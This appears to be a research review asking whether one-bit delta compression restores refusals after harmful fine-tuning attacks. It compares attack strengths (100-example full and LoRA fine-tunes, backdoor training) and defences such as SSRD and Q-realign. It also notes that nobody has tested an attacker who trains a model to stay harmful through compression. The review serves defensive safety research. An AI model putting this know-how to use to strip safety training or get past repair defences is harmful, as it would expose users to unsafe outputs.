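Later research on delta compression shows more clearly what customers might lose, although it mostly starts from plain pre-trained models. *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested BitDelta without tuning its scales, and it still did well. Fine-tuning had raised one model's score on HumanEval+, a programming test, from 31.1 to 57.9, and compression lowered it to 54.9, a loss of 11% of the gain. The same model lost 26% of its gain on another programming test. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect unsafe content, lost 20% of its gain on a test of social bias. A mathematics model scored slightly higher after compression than before.

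*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) reports that two sizes of WizardCoder, a programming model, lost three to four points. WizardMath 7B fell from 41.6 to 36.5 on school mathematics. The paper gives no scores for the starting models, but James Liu and colleagues measured 13.6 for Llama 2 7B on the same problems, which would make the loss about 18% of the gain from fine-tuning.

The losses are much larger after very heavy training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average change in a weight grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and existing compression methods performed worse. Across five heavily trained models, BitDelta lost an average of 56% of the gain from training. In one case, Qwen2.5 14B scored 64.2 on a set of competition problems, a reasoning model trained from it scored 92.3, and the compressed version of that reasoning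 model scored 21.0. Moving back towards the starting model can't by itself explain a score 43 points below it. The rounding error grows in proportion to the changes, and here it seems to have damaged abilities that the starting model already had.

A customer who brings a large, useful dataset therefore risks losing most of its value to one-bit compression. But Li and colleagues expect simple compression methods to preserve small fine-tunes well, so an attack that uses only 100 examples should survive. It largely did on Mistral, but not on the Llama 2 models.

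A threshold effect could reconcile these findings. Training on a hundred examples may change a model only just enough to stop it refusing, so that losing a third of the change makes it refuse again. Ordinary fine-tuning on a larger dataset may take a model well past such thresholds, while very heavy training makes the rounding error itself destructive. This is speculative, but it would explain why compression preserved what Vicuna learned in training and reversed a brief attack on a closely related model.

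### An experiment to separate the two explanations

The preprint lacks a comparison with a plain retreat. A researcher could take a fine-tuned model and shrink all of its changes by the same factor c, without any rounding:

W = W_b + c · (W_f − W_b)

Multiplying the delta weights by c gives the fine-tuned model at c = 1 and the starting model at c = 0. Measuring harm and task performance at many values in between would show how safe the scaled model is at each level of usefulness. If the one-bit model is no safer than the scaled model with the same task performance, a general reversion toward the starting model is enough to explain the results, and a company could get the same protection by lowering c. If the one-bit model is clearly safer, compression is reducing harmful behavior more than useful learning.

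The training data should combine harmful examples with a task that the starting model can't already do, so that both effects share one delta. It should also include a harmless habit with as many examples as the attack, since compression removed the marker sentence so easily. In a related design, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on useful and on harmful data, measuring how much of each update remained and how useful or harmful the resulting model was. It concluded that safety subspaces are not linearly distinct, which is evidence against an easy separation by direction in the weights. Selective repair may still be possible with a method designed to find harm, since the perturbation in *Panacea* (2025) restored safety with little loss of task performance, but BitDelta was not designed for that.

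The reverse experiment would show whether refusals have any special status. A researcher would take a model that has lost its safety training, fine-tune it on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and compress the delta. If compression tends to return a model to its earlier behavior, whatever that was, the new refusals should disappear about as readily as the compliant answers did on Llama 2 7B Chat, and the compressed model should be harmful again. James Liu and colleagues warned that their method might lose safety training in this way.

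## Would the protection hold against stronger attacks, and how does it compare with other defences?

Nobody has tested one-bit delta compression against the strongest fine-tuning attacks on the same models. When Yule Liu's group fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model complied with about a quarter of harmful requests. A study published three months later, which shares one author with Liu's preprint, reached 87% with the same number of examples. Several newer defences target harmful behaviour directly and seem to preserve more of what a customer trained the model to do, but most need harmful prompts or an unsafe model.

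### How strong the attacks were

Gong, Ran and colleagues, in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025), compared different ways of breaking a model's safety training under one set of tests. The study did not cover delta compression. Xinlei He is the only author the two papers share. The main targets were Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Beaver 7B, a research model whose safety training used only human preferences between answers. The attacks included changing the system prompt, fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers, fine-tuning without any harmful answers, and editing individual associations stored in the weights.

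Gong and colleagues measured harm by putting 50 harmful requests to each model, without a system prompt, and using a classifier to flag harmful answers. They measured usefulness with three standard question sets and ran each attack three times. Fine-tuning on harmful answers worked best. With 100 examples, it raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from 2% to 87%, while accuracy on the question sets fell by only about one point. Their attack without harmful answers reached 83% on the same model. Changing the system prompt had no effect on it.

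The table sets these success rates beside those from the delta preprint, before any compression. The ranges cover the preprint's two test prompts.

| Model | Preprint, starting model | Preprint, after 100 harmful examples | Gong and colleagues, starting model | Gong and colleagues, after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 24–27% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 26–27% | 2% | 89% |
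| Qwen2 7B | 9–27% | 16–24% | 30% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B (v0.1 and v0.2) | 37–60% | 93–95% | 64% | 95% |

Part of the gap on Llama and Qwen2 may come from measurement, since the two studies used different requests, judges and system prompts. The preprint's success rates are also unreliable and may understate how well its attacks worked. But the two studies' results before any attack were roughly the same. The rates for the Llama models were near zero in both, and the rate for Qwen2 was 27% in the preprint, with the plain prompt, and 30% in Gong and colleagues' study. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to a difference in how the groups trained the models.

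Gong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat for several times as many passes over the data and tried a wide range of training settings. A customer of a closed service may not be able to choose those settings, but this is less of an obstacle with a larger dataset, because Gong and colleagues found that the attack then worked under a wider range of settings.

Attack strength could matter a lot if refusals depend on a threshold, as the previous section suggested. If compression keeps about 64% of the change in the weights, it restores refusals only when the attack changed the weights by less than about 1.6 times (1/0.64) the amount needed to remove them. A longer training run may go well beyond that.

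The preprint's results against strong attacks are mixed. Compression removed little of the harm on Mistral, where the preprint's attacks were about as strong as those of Gong and colleagues, but it restored most of the refusals that Qwen2 had lost through backdoor training. So the method can undo some strong attacks, but its effect on a Llama model that has lost nearly all its refusals is unknown.

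### LoRA attacks

Yule Liu's group attacked its models only by fine-tuning all the weights. Many attackers would use LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters and can do more damage with less data. Gong and colleagues found that ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat by 41 points with full fine-tuning and by 89 points with LoRA. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on newer models, and LoRA again needed the fewest harmful examples, though some models resisted it better than others.

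A company could still apply one-bit compression to a LoRA model by first computing the full change in each matrix, which LoRA builds by multiplying two thin matrices. If the entries of these thin matrices follow bell curves and the matrices are eight numbers wide, the formula from the previous section gives k ≈ 0.60, close to the 0.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. Compression would then shrink LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning attacks by a similar proportion, and the result would depend on how far past the threshold the attack had gone. Trained matrices may not follow bell curves, so this estimate would need to be tested by experiment.

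Nor has anyone tested an attacker who expects the compression and trains the model to stay harmful after it.

### Repairing refusals directly

Gong and colleagues found it difficult for a company to stop attacks before they change the weights. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ten harmful examples that had passed two moderation filters raised the attack success rate by 63 points. They also tried three methods of removing harmful knowledge before fine-tuning, but the attack still raised the rate by at least 83 points. This leaves repair after fine-tuning, which delta compression also attempts.

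Their own repair method is called Self-supervised Representation Defense, or SSRD. As a model processes a request, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a representation. SSRD pulls the fine-tuned model's representations of harmful requests back to their values in the starting model. It takes 50 harmful requests and trains the model to reduce the average distance between the two sets of representations:

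L = (1/50) · Σ |eᵢ − eᵢ⁰|

Here eᵢ is the fine-tuned model's representation of request i, and eᵢ⁰ is the starting model's. The training needs no answers, so nobody has to write safe replies. The table shows how much higher the attack success rate was than the starting model's, before and after the repair, in attacks that used 100 harmful examples.

| Model and attack | Before SSRD | After SSRD |
|---|---|---|
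| Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning | +84 points | +4 points |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | +84 points | +24 points |
| Beaver 7B, full fine-tuning | +50 points | 0 points |
| Mistral 7B, full fine-tuning | +32 points | +21 points |

SSRD also worked on Qwen2 7B, where it turned a rise of 52 points into a small fall. For comparison, Gong and colleagues tried ordinary safety training with 1,000 requests and safe answers. On the fully fine-tuned Llama model, it only reduced the rise from 84 points to 62.

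Mistral is again the exception. SSRD removed about a third of the added harm. Delta compression removed a similar share, 15% to 36%, although the two studies measured harm differently. Gong and colleagues attribute the weak result to Mistral's limited original safety training. That explains why neither method can make Mistral safe, but it doesn't explain why the repaired model stayed 21 points above its starting level.

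SSRD seems to preserve more of what a customer gains from fine-tuning than delta compression does. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 harmless mathematics problems, which raised its GSM8K score by 5.6 points and its attack success rate by 8. SSRD removed all of the added harm and kept 5.1 points of the improvement. The fully fine-tuned Beaver and Mistral models kept all of their improvement. Delta compression removed about a third or more of the trivia gain in most tests on the Llama models, though trivia and mathematics may respond differently. Gong and colleagues tested harmful and harmless training separately, so it is unclear how much useful learning SSRD would preserve when one upload contains both.

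They also attacked and repaired the same models three times in a row. SSRD could still restore refusals in most cases, though Mistral was again an exception. Delta compression hasn't been tested against repeated attacks, but a company could avoid the problem by starting each new customer's fine-tuning from the original chat model.

### Choosing which changes to keep

One-bit compression treats every entry of a matrix's delta the same way. Two other defences also work on the delta but select which changes to keep. Safe Delta, by Lu and colleagues, estimates how much fine-tuning has reduced safety, keeps the changes that add the most usefulness while limiting the safety loss, and then adds a correction to offset the loss that remains. They report that it preserved safety on four datasets without reducing the benefit of harmless training.

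*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) presents IRR, which removes the fine-tuning changes that conflict with safety. A company needs a deliberately unsafe copy of the model to find these changes. Most of the experiments used harmless fine-tuning that had weakened safety by accident, so they provide less evidence about how IRR would perform against a determined attacker.

In one of the paper's comparisons, DARE, a compression method that deletes weight changes at random, did not restore safety, so losing part of the delta isn't enough by itself. But DARE also enlarges the remaining changes to keep the average effect the same. One-bit compression makes no such correction and moves the model roughly a third of the way back towards its starting point. DARE's failure therefore fits the idea that refusals return because of this overall movement back.

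### Repair through quantization

Full-model quantization barely weakened the preprint's attacks, but in *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) added a second objective to quantization and used it to restore refusals.

They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the starting model to tell representations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. Then they quantize the fine-tuned model to eight bits and adjust the settings that control how values are scaled and where extreme ones are cut off. The adjustment keeps the representations of harmless prompts close to their existing values and pushes those of harmful prompts back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the starting model would refuse. This step uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and takes about 40 minutes for a 7B model on one consumer graphics card.

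Tan and colleagues tested this on LoRA models. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 51% of harmful prompts, and Q-realign reduced this to 11%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell by less than a point. When a tenth of the data was harmful, Q-realign reduced the rate from 60% to 6% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 67% to 4% on Gemma 2 9B, and accuracy fell by about two points.

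The paper is inconsistent about whether the undefended models were quantized too, so ordinary quantization might account for some of the improvement. The preprint's int8 results suggest that it accounts for only a small part. Tan and colleagues found that quantizing both the weights and the model's intermediate values to four bits lowered the harm to 3%, but only because the model had become incoherent.

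A defence that works against a weak attack can largely fail against a stronger one. *Panacea*'s method lowered the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 13% when 5% of the training data were harmful, but only from 51% to 41% when 20% were. The lack of such tests for delta compression is therefore a practical concern.

### What each defence requires

| Defence | What it changes | What the company needs | What it is reported to preserve |
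|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit delta compression | The size of every change in the inner layers | The starting model and ordinary web text | Most refusals on Llama 2, and part of the useful training |
| SSRD | The weights, through a short LoRA training run | The starting model and 50 harmful requests | Nearly all of the gain in mathematics |
| Safe Delta | Selected changes, plus a correction | An estimate of the safety loss | The benefit of harmless training |
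| IRR | Changes that conflict with safety | A deliberately unsafe copy of the model | The remaining changes |
| Q-realign | The quantization settings of the whole model | Trained classifiers, 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones | Accuracy to within about two points |

Delta compression has one clear advantage over the other defences in this list. The company doesn't have to specify what it is looking for, which could help against backdoors. SSRD and Q-realign adjust a model's response to harmful prompts that the company already has, and those prompts won't contain an attacker's secret trigger. Neither method's experiments included backdoors, but delta compression removed most of a backdoor on the Llama models without any knowledge of the trigger. Delta compression also removes legitimate training, because it doesn't take the content of the training into account.

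The reported scores can't show which defence is best. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty methods for repairing safety after fine-tuning, and note that researchers typically test each one on their own damaged model with their own judge. *SafeTune* is a software library for running such methods under the same conditions, and users can add new ones. Its tests include harmless prompts that sound alarming, which would show whether a repaired model refuses too much. Yule Liu's group didn't test for excessive refusal.

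### Why ordinary quantization can weaken safety

Other research finds that quantization makes models less safe, which seems at first to contradict the preprint. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama 2 7B Chat to four bits with three methods that involve some retraining, using ten harmless examples. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization and 17% to 42% afterwards. Some of the increase may come from the retraining, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

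They also tested AWQ, which involves no retraining, with settings that made the model choose words more randomly. Under those settings, attacks succeeded 30% of the time before quantization, 39% with eight bits and 42% with four.

Quantization's effect on safety varies between models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that GPTQ lowered the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 83% to 79%, and AWQ lowered it to 81%. Gemma 7B Instruct stayed at about 93% with either method. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) identifies QLoRA, which trains LoRA additions on top of a four-bit model, as a particular risk.

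These results are compatible with the preprint's. Full-model quantization also rounds the weights that produce refusals, which can make a safe model less safe, whereas delta compression distorts only the customer's changes and can damage an attack contained in them. The slight rises in harmfulness under GPTQ in the preprint fit this explanation.

A company should therefore be careful about also quantizing the starting model to save more memory, because this could weaken the refusals that delta compression is supposed to restore.

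The choice of sample text also matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ten harmless examples with ten harmful ones, attack success after one of the four-bit methods rose from 19% to 77%. BitDelta's tuning step can learn much less from its sample text, but a company should still choose that text itself rather than take it from the customer's upload.

### No independent test so far

Searches of arXiv by title and author found no independent test of the preprint's safety claim, and no paper that cites it. Tan and colleagues, writing more than a year later, described quantization as "largely overlooked from a safety recovery perspective" and did not mention the preprint. All the evidence that one-bit delta compression weakens malicious fine-tuning therefore comes from the group that proposed it as a defence. A replication would be fairly easy, because the models and the BitDelta method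 are public. Another group could attack Llama 2 7B Chat as strongly as Gong and colleagues did, compress the delta, and count how many refusals return.
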